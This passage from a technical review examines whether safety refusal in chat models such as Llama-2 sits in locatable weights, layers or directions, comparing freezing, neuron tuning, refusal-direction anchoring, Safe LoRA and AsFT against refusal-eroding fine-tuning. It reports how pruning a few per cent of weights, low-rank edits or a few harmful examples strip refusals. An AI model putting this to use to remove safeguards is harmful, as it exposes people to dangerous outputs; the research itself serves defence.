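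Premise 4 is therefore only partly supported. Re-fine-tuning seems to reduce the same signal that ablation removes, but nobody has shown that this reduction accounts for most of the lost refusals. Researchers could test this directly in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models by resetting the activation along the refusal direction, for each request, to its value in the original model. They could then count how many refusals return and check whether harmless requests still get answers. Most refusals should return if fine-tuning only weakened the signal, but few should if the main cause was stronger compliance or damage elsewhere. A similar repair after harmful fine-tuning worked in OLMo and failed in Llama, so the answer may well differ between models.

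## Freezing the located weights during fine-tuning

If premise 5 is right, a model will keep its safeguard when further fine-tuning can't change the located part. To test this, researchers freeze that part, fine-tune the rest of the model on data that normally weakens refusal, and count how often the model still refuses.

### How to read a freezing test

If the refusals disappear anyway, either the researchers froze the wrong part or training bypassed it. Training can do this easily because freezing a component's weights doesn't fix its activations. A frozen neuron still takes its input from earlier layers, and changes to those layers can stop it from activating even though its own weights stay the same, as happened to the toxic neurons in GPT-2 after DPO. Training can also leave the component working but strengthen the suppressed ability until it overcomes the suppression.

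The result is also ambiguous when refusals survive. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) objects that freezing safety parameters limits how far a model can adapt. A model with fewer trainable weights may learn less of everything, so the same refusals might have survived a shorter training run. A convincing test therefore needs two controls: a second model with an equally large part frozen somewhere else, and a check that the frozen models learned the new task about as well as an unfrozen one.

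### Weights that matter for safety and little else

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat that help the model refuse but contribute little to its other abilities. They scored each weight w by the average of |w × ∂L/∂w|, where L is the negative log-probability of a given answer. Jain and colleagues had used a similar score to prune their counting model. Wei, Huang and colleagues computed the score separately for harmful requests with refusals and for ordinary instructions with helpful answers. In each row of each weight matrix, they took the top q% of weights for safety and discarded any that were also in the top p% for ordinary instructions. They call single weights "neurons", although a neuron normally has thousands of weights. With both cut-offs at 5%, 2.4% of the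 weights remained, so about half of the top safety weights were also among the most important for general use.

Setting that 2.4% to zero raised attack success on 100 harmful requests from about 0% to 92%, where any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. Average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% to 51%. Guessing would score about 37.5% on this mix of two-option and four-option questions, so the model lost about a third of its margin over chance, though the team describes the loss of general ability as mild. Removing 0.9% of the weights, with different cut-offs, left accuracy at 58%. This model still refused 94% of requests in ordinary use, but attack success reached 97% when the team appended optimised strings to the requests.

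Discarding the shared weights was essential. When the team removed the top-scoring safety weights without first discarding the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. A model that can no longer write sensible text also stops refusing, so its high attack success would not be evidence about safety.

The team isolated a smaller part by working with output directions instead of single weights. For each weight matrix W, they removed

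ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W.

Here Πₛ keeps the few output directions that matter most when the model writes refusals, and I − Πᵤ deletes their components along the directions that matter most for ordinary answers. If the main safety direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the main general direction is (1, 0), the edit removes only the (0, 0.8) part. Removing at most six of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix raised attack success to 71% and left accuracy at 58%. Removing up to about 100 ranks, or 2.5%, gave similar results.

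The rank result is cleaner because the edit barely reduced general ability. But the edit applies to seven matrices in every layer, so it doesn't show where in the network refusal happens. Ablating the refusal direction doesn't show this either.

### Freezing the safety-critical weights

Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on small samples of Alpaca and froze the weights with the highest safety scores. The table gives attack success after training:

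| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the weights helped only when fine-tuning used ten examples, and even then attack success was 23% with two thirds of the weights frozen. This partial success is hard to interpret because the team didn't test freezing a random two thirds of the weights, which might have preserved just as many refusals.

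The failures with 50 and 100 examples are more informative, because refusal collapsed even though the weights whose removal destroys it had not changed. The frozen weights were the top ones for safety, including those that also matter for general use, so they were not the same set as the isolated 2.4%. But the isolated weights came from the top few per cent by the same kind of score, so even the smallest frozen set should have contained nearly all of them.

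Wei and colleagues infer that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism, which would be easy if that mechanism occupies so few weights. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning breaks something else that refusal needs, without forming a new pathway. Their removal experiment showed that refusal needs the isolated weights, but it didn't rule out other requirements. The team compared only the models' answers, so their results fit both explanations.

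### Safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) got a much better result by freezing whole layers. They compared how the internal vectors for malicious and normal requests change from layer to layer, and identified a band of consecutive middle layers crucial for telling them apart. They found where the band starts and ends by scaling the weights of candidate layers and measuring how often the model refused harmless requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the band covers layers 6 to 14, counting from 0.

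Freezing these layers largely preserved refusal, whereas full fine-tuning destroyed it. They make up nine of the model's 32 layers, or 28%. Wei and colleagues froze about the same share without success in one of their tests, so the amount frozen can't explain the difference. Freezing complete layers might work better than Wei and colleagues' approach, which left trainable weights in every layer, but the two teams also used different data and training methods.

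The protection was much weaker on harder data. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. They tested safety with plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, which disguise a request to get past the model's refusal. Before fine-tuning, attack success averaged 6.1%, and the model solved 41.6% of the reasoning problems and 21.8% of the problems in GSM8K.

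| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, no freeze | Attack success, layers frozen | Task accuracy, no freeze | Task accuracy, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and dialogue | 61.2% | 47.4% | 66.0% | 59.6% |
| Same, plus 100 harmful examples | 67.1% | 76.2% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| GSM8K | 51.4% | 49.0% | 32.2% | 26.4% |

In the first row, freezing prevented about a quarter of the rise in attack success and about a quarter of the gain in accuracy, as one would expect if the frozen model had simply learned less. On GSM8K, freezing prevented more than half of the gain in accuracy and barely improved safety. When the data included harmful examples, the frozen model ended up less safe than the unfrozen one.

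These results don't show that the original experiment was wrong. Du and colleagues trained LoRA corrections on the attention matrices, while Li and colleagues fine-tuned the layers' own weights, and jailbreaks are a harder test than plain requests. Du and colleagues didn't repeat the test of freezing individual weights, because earlier work had found it ineffective. They also didn't try freezing an equal-sized part of the model elsewhere, so the effect of freezing these particular layers can't be separated from the effect of training fewer layers.

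### Freezing an equal number of other layers

Lee and colleagues added that control in 2026. They had used patching to find, for each of six chat models, the depth at which the original model's internal state restores refusal after harmful fine-tuning. They then froze every layer up to that depth (the first 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B) and repeated the fine-tuning on the layers above. For comparison, they froze the same number of layers from the other end of the network.

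After training on 100 harmful examples with the located layers frozen, all six models refused at most 4% of harmful requests, down from more than 90% before training. The models with the other layers frozen did about as badly. Full fine-tuning of Llama with the located layers frozen gave the same result. The team also froze the published safety layers in four models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training, these models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests, and freezing a band of equal width higher in the network worked about as well. Li and colleagues had tested their method on ordinary instructions and on data with a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), so the newer result limits their claim without contradicting it.

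Counting refusals slightly overstates the failure. A separate safety classifier rated 89% to 95% of OLMo-2-13B's answers unsafe after unrestricted training, but only 23% to 63% when the located layers were frozen. With the other layers frozen, the figure stayed at 89% to 96%, so the located layers evidently have some special role. But the models no longer refused in the usual way. Across the six models, the share of answers that were safe but contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Many of these answers repeated the request and then commented that it was illegal or unkind.

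With fewer harmful examples, the freeze worked much better. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused, as a range over three training runs where all three were usable:

| Model and number of harmful examples | No freeze | Located layers frozen | Equal number frozen at other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B, 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
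| Tülu-3-8B, 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The Llama and OLMo results are strong evidence that the position of the frozen layers matters. Yi is a poor test of position because the team froze 40 of its 48 layers, and the first 40 and last 40 share 32 layers. The sixth model, OLMo-2-13B, is missing because fine-tuning on so few examples didn't remove its refusals even without freezing.

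None of these runs trained the model on a useful task, so Lee and colleagues also trained Llama on 95 ordinary examples mixed with five harmful ones. Its refusal rate fell to 0–10% with no layers frozen and to 2–6% with the other layers frozen, but stayed at 74–92% with the located layers frozen. The average error on held-out answers to ordinary instructions fell from 1.94 to 1.44–1.53 with no layers frozen and to 1.52–1.56 with the located layers frozen, so the model learned nearly as much with those layers frozen.

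This is the best support for premise 5, because the experiment has both controls, but the effect holds only within a narrow range. When 15 of the 100 examples were harmful, the frozen model refused 8% to 14% of requests, and with 35 it refused at most 4%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the freeze can protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but cannot stop someone who chooses how many to include.

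The role of location is unclear even when there are few fine-tuning examples. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that teach it to adopt an obedient persona raised its jailbreak rate to 99.8%. Freezing the bottom three layers during training lowered the rate to 79.6%, and freezing the bottom six lowered it to 1.2%. Those six layers end just below the safety band that Li and colleagues identified, so a freeze can prevent nearly all of the damage from ten examples without covering any layer in that band.

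### Where training goes instead

Lee and colleagues also looked inside the frozen models, which Wei and colleagues had not done. They repeated the patching on Llama-3.1-8B after training with different numbers of layers frozen, and recorded the first layer at which the original model's state brought back at least half of the refusals that could be restored:

| Frozen layers | First layer that restores refusal |
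|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15–18 |
| 0–17 | 27–28 |
| 0–23 | 29–30 or later |

Part of this shift is unavoidable. The original and fine-tuned models are identical below the frozen boundary, so patching there changes nothing and the transition has to appear above it. Only its distance from the boundary is informative. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, training could change layers 18 to 24, but supplying the original state after any of them still didn't restore refusal, so the damage that mattered was in the last few layers. In the other five models, it was also above the boundary, but usually by only two to four layers.

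As a check, the team patched in the opposite direction, copying late states from the Llama retrained with frozen weights into the original model. Refusal fell to zero. With late states from a model trained on harmless data, refusal was still 70% to 85%, so mixing two models doesn't alone explain the effect.

This is direct evidence that training can go around a frozen part. When the middle layers were frozen, harmful fine-tuning broke refusal in later layers instead, by changing fewer matrices more strongly. In Llama, as more layers were frozen, the total size of the weight change fell to 0.55 times its former value, while the average change per trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times. It still isn't clear whether the training built a new pathway in the sense Wei and colleagues meant or broke a later step of the old one.

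Freezing a band of middle layers can't be a complete defence, however accurately researchers locate the band, because a refusal has to pass through every layer and training can disrupt it in the layers left unfrozen. Training only the bottom four layers lowered refusal to 32% or less in all six models, and most of the answers were rated unsafe. Training only the top four lowered refusal to 16% or less in five models, but OLMo-2-13B still refused 57% to 69% of requests.

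When only the last layer was trainable, OLMo-2-13B kept 90% to 96% of its refusals and gave no unsafe answers, while four of the other models lost nearly all their refusals. But freezing everything except one layer doesn't test a located component.

### Training only the located neurons

Researchers can also reverse the test by freezing everything except the located part and training the model to refuse. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, did this with MLP neurons. They fitted linear probes to neuron activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, much like the activation contrasts used in other searches for safety neurons. They then selected neurons whose probe weights were unusually high for their layer, grouped those that respond to similar requests, and trained one shared change to each group's input weights.

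The training set had 20,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless questions with answers. The table gives average results for ten chat models on 1,000 jailbreak prompts kept out of training:

| Training | Trainable numbers | Attack success | Attack success, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| Selected neurons only (NeST) | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% |
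| LoRA, rank 1 | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| All weights | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 3.2% |

Changing the selected neurons worked about as well as changing the whole model, according to the first judge. But rank-1 LoRA was almost as good according to the second, so the advantage of choosing particular neurons is less certain than the main result suggests. General ability also declined somewhat, with average MMLU accuracy falling from 60.9% to 57.2%.

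In the more relevant experiment, Behrouzi and colleagues took ten variants of chat models that other developers had already fine-tuned on subjects such as medicine, finance and mathematics. Attack success averaged 53.8% in these variants, up from 44.5% in the original chat models. The team then trained the variants, updating the neurons it had selected in the original models, and attack success fell to 0.8%.

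This shows that a small set of neurons is sufficient to make a model refuse, but not that fine-tuning had weakened refusal by changing them. If the method had only reversed the damage from fine-tuning, attack success should have returned to about 44.5%, so most of the improvement must come from new safety training. These neurons could be a convenient place to add a safeguard even if the original one was elsewhere in the model.

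It isn't clear that these particular neurons are needed either, because Behrouzi and colleagues didn't train an equal number of random neurons in the same way. That control matters because Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits to random attention heads often worked as well as edits to carefully chosen ones. The closest evidence is a comparison of selection thresholds. A looser threshold, which admits more neurons, lowered attack success to 0.5%, and a stricter one raised it to 3.7%. This could mean that the stricter threshold excluded important safety neurons, or only that training works better with more neurons to adjust.

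Behrouzi and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, an earlier method that selects neurons by how much they affect the processing of harmful requests. It left average attack success at 50.4%, higher than with no training, although it adjusted far more weights than NeST did. Zhao and colleagues (2025) had successfully used the same method to give base models a safety mechanism in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. The results may differ because Behrouzi and colleagues used jailbreaks meant to evade ordinary refusal training. The mixed results also mean that tuning neurons labelled as safety neurons doesn't reliably make a model safe.

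Zhao and colleagues propose a variant for models that will be fine-tuned later. It separates the safety neurons from the "foundation" neurons that support general abilities, so that training on a new task is less likely to change the safety neurons. This could help with benign data, where damage to refusal is a side effect. When the data rewards harmful answers, keeping the safety neurons unchanged does no more than freezing them would, and freezing more than half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B failed within 25 examples.

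## Keeping fine-tuning away from safety directions

Unlike freezing, anchoring lets weights move but penalises or removes changes along directions that seem to matter for safety. Some versions act on the refusal signal itself, so they test premise 5 more directly than freezing does.

### Drift of the refusal direction

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du and colleagues fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on reasoning problems and Alpaca dialogues. During training they repeatedly recomputed each layer's refusal direction and measured its cosine similarity with the original. The similarity fell in all three models, most sharply in the first of ten epochs. The drift grew with depth in the Llama models, while in Qwen2 it was strongest in the middle layers and also large in the deep ones.

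Du and colleagues suspected that this drift was a cause of the lost refusals, but cosine similarity can't establish that because it ignores length. Suppose the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests starts at (4, 0). If training shrinks it to (2, 0), the similarity stays at 1 even though the refusal signal has halved. If training changes it to (4, 3), the similarity falls to 0.8, but the two kinds of request are still as far apart along the original direction as before. Cao and colleagues had found shrinkage along the original direction, which is different from the rotation that Du and colleagues measured.

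Rotation would matter most if the later layers no longer responded to the original direction. They apparently still did in the medical version of Llama 2, where writing the original direction back into the weights lowered one measure of attack success. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* also notes that the direction may appear at a different layer and token after fine-tuning, so comparing directions at a fixed position may not distinguish rotation from relocation.

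### Holding the projection in place

To test their suspicion, Du and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. They call the method ProCon, for projection constraint. Let r be the original model's refusal direction at some layer, and h(t) the activation there at token t of the training answer. The projection is

z(t) = r·h(t),

and the new loss is

total loss = ordinary loss + α × sum over layers and answer tokens of |z(t) now − z(t) at the start|.

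If a token's projection onto r was 1.5 before training and is now 1.1, the token adds 0.4α to the loss. The activation can still change freely in directions orthogonal to r.

The penalty applies only to the training text. If that text is benign, the penalty does not directly constrain the projections of harmful requests onto r. Any protection depends on whether updates that preserve the projections of benign answers also preserve those of harmful requests.

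With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the models generally kept their gains on the reasoning task, and attack success fell moderately. Raising α to 1 or 2 made them safer, but they learned the task less well. Since most of the drift came early, the team also tried a warm-up with strong anchoring, which lasted about four epochs for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2, before the usual ten epochs with no penalty. In some versions they also added 1,000 safety examples to the data, reasoning that benign text alone covers only one side of the refusal direction.

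The table gives average attack success on plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. In the last column, the training data also contained 100 harmful examples:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 | Llama 2, harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% | 67.1% |
| Light anchoring throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong anchoring as warm-up | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% | 39.8% |
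| Ordinary, safety examples | 35.3% | – | – | 46.4% |
| Light anchoring, safety examples | 17.0% | 12.5% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Warm-up, safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

Every anchored model in the table scored within one point of ordinary fine-tuning on the reasoning task. This is a clear advantage over freezing the safety layers, which lowered Llama 2's score on the benign data by about six points.

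Light anchoring, which holds the projection steady on the training text, prevented 59% of the rise in attack success in Llama 2 and 65% in Qwen2, but only 13% in Llama 3. When the training data included harmful examples, it prevented 18% of the rise in Llama 2.

Anchoring alone doesn't explain all of the best results in the table. In Llama 2, the safety examples alone lowered attack success from 61.2% to 35.3%, and the warm-up lowered it further to 12.9%, so both contributed. The team didn't train Llama 3 or Qwen2 on the safety examples alone. In Llama 3, adding them to light anchoring cut attack success from 62.7% to 12.5%, so they may be responsible for most of the improvement. The safety examples look less useful on another measure, a judge model's rating of the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5. The average was 1.39 after the warm-up alone and 1.44 after the warm-up with safety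 examples. Any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a successful attack, so the examples may have lowered attack success partly by teaching the model to use such phrases.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence. Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance after benign fine-tuning varied between random seeds by a median of 5 points and a maximum of 26.

### What the parts of ProCon contribute

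Anchoring only the last layer was less effective than anchoring every layer, leaving attack success at 48.3% in Llama 2, 69.7% in Llama 3 and 46.1% in Qwen2. This suggests that the damage isn't confined to the output, but it doesn't identify a small part of the network to protect.

The warm-up result is more surprising, because the protection largely survived ten epochs of training with no penalty. Keeping a light penalty after the warm-up brought no consistent gain. The extra training doesn't explain the result, since ordinary fine-tuning for as many epochs made the models less safe and no better at the task. Perhaps the warm-up lets a model fit the new data while staying close to its old state, so later updates are smaller. If so, other ways of restraining early training might work too. SWAT, an earlier method, uses a warm-up to shift learning onto modules less important for safety, without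 anchoring the refusal direction. It did worse than ProCon's warm-up in Llama 2 (27.8%) and Qwen2 (55.9%), but better in Llama 3 (31.4%).

The ProCon experiments don't test anchoring a random direction, the control a localization claim most needs. But activations typically extend only a little way along a random direction in thousands of dimensions, so a penalty there would hardly restrain training. A fairer comparison would anchor a direction that drifts about as much as the refusal direction but is unrelated to harm, such as the one that separates long requests from short ones. Without that comparison, ProCon shows that anchoring reduces the damage, but not that anchoring the refusal direction works better than anchoring other directions.

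*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) anchors several refusal directions at once. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains small edits to the activations, penalising the part of each edit that lies in the space spanned by a refusal cone. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success after fine-tuning was 41% with no penalty, 12% with a moderate one and 7% with the strongest, the same as in the original model. The score on useful tasks fell from 78.1% with no penalty to 77.2% and then 74.9%. Because only the penalty differed, this is a cleaner comparison than one between separate defences.

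However, the space they protected may contain much more than refusal. Before fine-tuning, activations on harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with their projection onto this space, so about 83% of their squared length lay inside it. For a single refusal direction in the same model, Epifantsev and colleagues had measured a similarity of only 0.11 to 0.12. Penalising edits in a space that holds most of the activation could protect many behaviours at once. A comparison with a space that holds as much of the activation, but was chosen without reference to refusal, would show how much of the benefit is specific to refusal.

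### Safe LoRA

Anchoring can also work on the weights. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's, which they call the alignment matrix:

V = W(chat) − W(base)

They fine-tune the chat model with LoRA as usual, then compare each correction ΔW with CΔW, where

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If the two are too dissimilar, they replace ΔW with CΔW. The idea is that a correction that departs from the changes made during alignment is probably unsafe. The method needs no extra data or training.

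Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Safe LoRA replaced the corrections to seven of 64 matrices, which lowered attack success from 45.5% to 8.8% and the summary score from 50.7% to 49.8%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed replacements in about 35% of its matrices, and attack success fell from 20.6% to 10.3%. For Llama 2 trained on Alpaca, Safe LoRA lowered attack success from 86.7% to 6.7%. It was much less effective on the reasoning data that Du and colleagues used, where attack success fell only from 61.2% to 42.6% and task accuracy dropped from 66.0% to 57.2%.

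C rescales the correction as well as projecting it onto a safe subspace (the set of all combinations of some chosen directions). For example, if V is a 2×2 matrix with 0.2 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its columns span the whole plane, so a true projection would leave the correction (1, 1) unchanged. C shrinks it to about (0.18, 0.04). Safe LoRA might therefore work largely by undoing the fine-tuning in the matrices it changes. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on harmful examples alone and replaced every correction, the model ended with an attack success rate of 3.03% and a quality score of 6.34, compared with 3.03% and 6.31 for the original model.

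Lee and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They applied a projection in the style of Safe LoRA to two ordinary harmful fine-tunes. For comparison, they shrank each fine-tuning update to the same size as its projected version without changing its direction. The projection restored refusal rates to 88–96% for one fine-tune and 80–94% for the other, compared with 48–78% and 28–70% for shrinking. Projecting onto random subspaces also restored much less refusal. The alignment matrix evidently contains useful information about which changes to keep, at least in this model, although much of the repair comes from shrinking. The projection did no better than shrinking against fine-tunes designed to get around such defences.

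### AsFT

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, apply a similar idea during training instead of afterwards. They split each update into a part within the subspace derived from the alignment matrix and a part perpendicular to it, and penalise the perpendicular part:

loss = task loss + λ‖ΔW(perpendicular)‖²

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to new harmful requests, then accuracy on the task:

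| Task | Unsafe, ordinary | Unsafe, Safe LoRA | Unsafe, AsFT | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 48.0% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 94.5% | 89.2% | 93.3% |
| News topics | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 56.0% | 36.0% | 14.4% | 23.8% | 23.6% | 26.0% |
| General instructions | 20.4% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 49.8% | 54.7% | 58.9% |

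This is an impressive defence, but the evidence for a special safety direction is weaker. Yang and colleagues report that harmful updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random updates, and infer that harmful changes are concentrated at right angles to it. But both figures are very close to zero, and in so large a space nearly any update is almost perpendicular to a given direction. Penalising everything perpendicular to it would therefore be much like penalising the size of the whole update. AsFT applies its projection to each matrix separately and may spare more of the update, but the team didn't compare it with a plain penalty on size.

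The opposite penalty, on movement along the alignment direction, left the models unsafe at every strength tested. That would also happen if fine-tuning hardly moved the weights in that direction even without the penalty.

A variant of AsFT for models with no public base version estimates a harmful direction from harmful data and steers training away from it, leaving other changes unrestricted. On the news task, averaged over five training set sizes, this variant lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 14.8% to 9.0%. Ordinary AsFT, which restricts training more broadly, lowered it to 3.2%.

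### Searching for a distinct safety subspace

Safe LoRA and AsFT both assume that changes within the alignment subspace are relatively safe. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. They ranked the directions in each alignment matrix by how much the weights had changed along them. They then fine-tuned each chat model separately on maths problems and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update along the top-ranked directions. As a control, they kept the same number of directions chosen at random from the same matrix.

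In Llama-2 7B, harmful training raised the average harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 out of 5, and maths training raised accuracy from 20% to 30%. After projection, the results were:

| Directions kept | Harmfulness, top directions | Harmfulness, random | Maths, top directions | Maths, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.34 | 1.91 | 24% | 23% |
| 50% | 2.61 | 2.09 | 26% | 25% |
| 75% | 2.90 | 2.63 | 28% | 28% |

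Keeping only the part of an update along the alignment directions preserved more of the harmful learning than keeping the part along random directions. If the alignment directions were safe, this should have removed most of the harmful learning. For both useful and harmful updates, the share of squared length kept was about the same as with random directions, so the updates weren't unusually concentrated along the top directions. The top directions seem to have more effect on behaviour per unit of change, whatever the model is learning.

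This appears to conflict with the test by Lee and colleagues, in which projecting onto an alignment subspace removed harm better than a random projection did. The two teams used different models and built their projections differently, and neither experiment shows which difference matters.

Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were harmful, then removed the top alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions hurt maths more than removing random ones did, without reducing harmfulness any faster. General ability, measured by MMLU, and refusal of harmless requests both stayed about the same in the two Qwen models they checked, so neither explains the result.

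An overlap test then looked for a safety subspace that the alignment matrix might have missed. Let Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates as perpendicular unit vectors, with k₁ and k₂ directions each. The overlap is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. A shared safety subspace should make harmful training overlap most with alignment, since both change safety, in opposite directions. The largest overlap was between harmful and useful training. That is less decisive than it sounds, because those two updates started from the same model and used the same training method, while the alignment matrix came from the developer's much broader training.

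The team therefore repeated the weight tests on base models that they had safety-trained themselves. The results were similar, but the safety training was weak. Their Llama-2 7B still scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat model, so it may not have had much of a safety mechanism to find.

They also compared the main directions of the activations for 5,000 maths prompts with those for two harmful sets of the same size. The harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. This is evidence against a separate region for harmful text, but not against a refusal direction. Two groups of activations can vary along the same main directions and still have different means along another direction, and researchers use such a difference in means to find the refusal direction. Cao and colleagues' probes separated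 harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in models of this kind.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute that safety occupies a stable linear subspace that developers can protect without affecting anything else. Their results support their position, though they tested only linear subspaces. A developer who keeps fine-tuning from changing such a subspace should expect either to block some useful learning or to allow some harmful learning.

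### Partial protection without a clean separation

Even if safety and useful learning overlap, a defence can still be useful as long as the harm it prevents outweighs the learning lost. ProCon cut attack success in Llama 2 by more than half with no measurable loss in task performance. In *RefusalGuard*, the moderate penalty lowered attack success by 29 points and usefulness by less than one point. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports an even better trade-off in Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K. Its method uses a projector meant to prevent harmful shifts in the model's activations. Removing the projector raised the harmful score from 3.6% to 52.0%, while accuracy changed only from 28.0% to 28.6%.

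The timing of the restriction may explain why these results look much better than those of Ponkshe and colleagues, who removed directions after training had finished. If learning a task requires a total change of 4, and ordinary training puts 2 into a safety-relevant direction and 2 into another, deleting the safety-relevant part afterwards loses half of the learning. With a penalty from the start, training can put all 4 into the other direction. Directions shared by safety and the task are therefore a serious obstacle only if the task can't be learned without them.

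A defence can also protect refusal during fine-tuning by constraining the model's outputs instead of an internal direction. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model's confidence in a small set of safety-related tokens close to that of a safety-trained reference model, and leaves other tokens largely unconstrained. It reports that this prevents refusal from degrading while the model still adapts to its task. Because preserving the right outputs can protect refusal, a successful defence is poor evidence of where refusal is located.

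The freezing tests showed that a model can also learn harmful behaviour by another route. This is probably why light anchoring protected Llama 2 far less once the data contained 100 harmful examples, which directly pushed training towards such a route.
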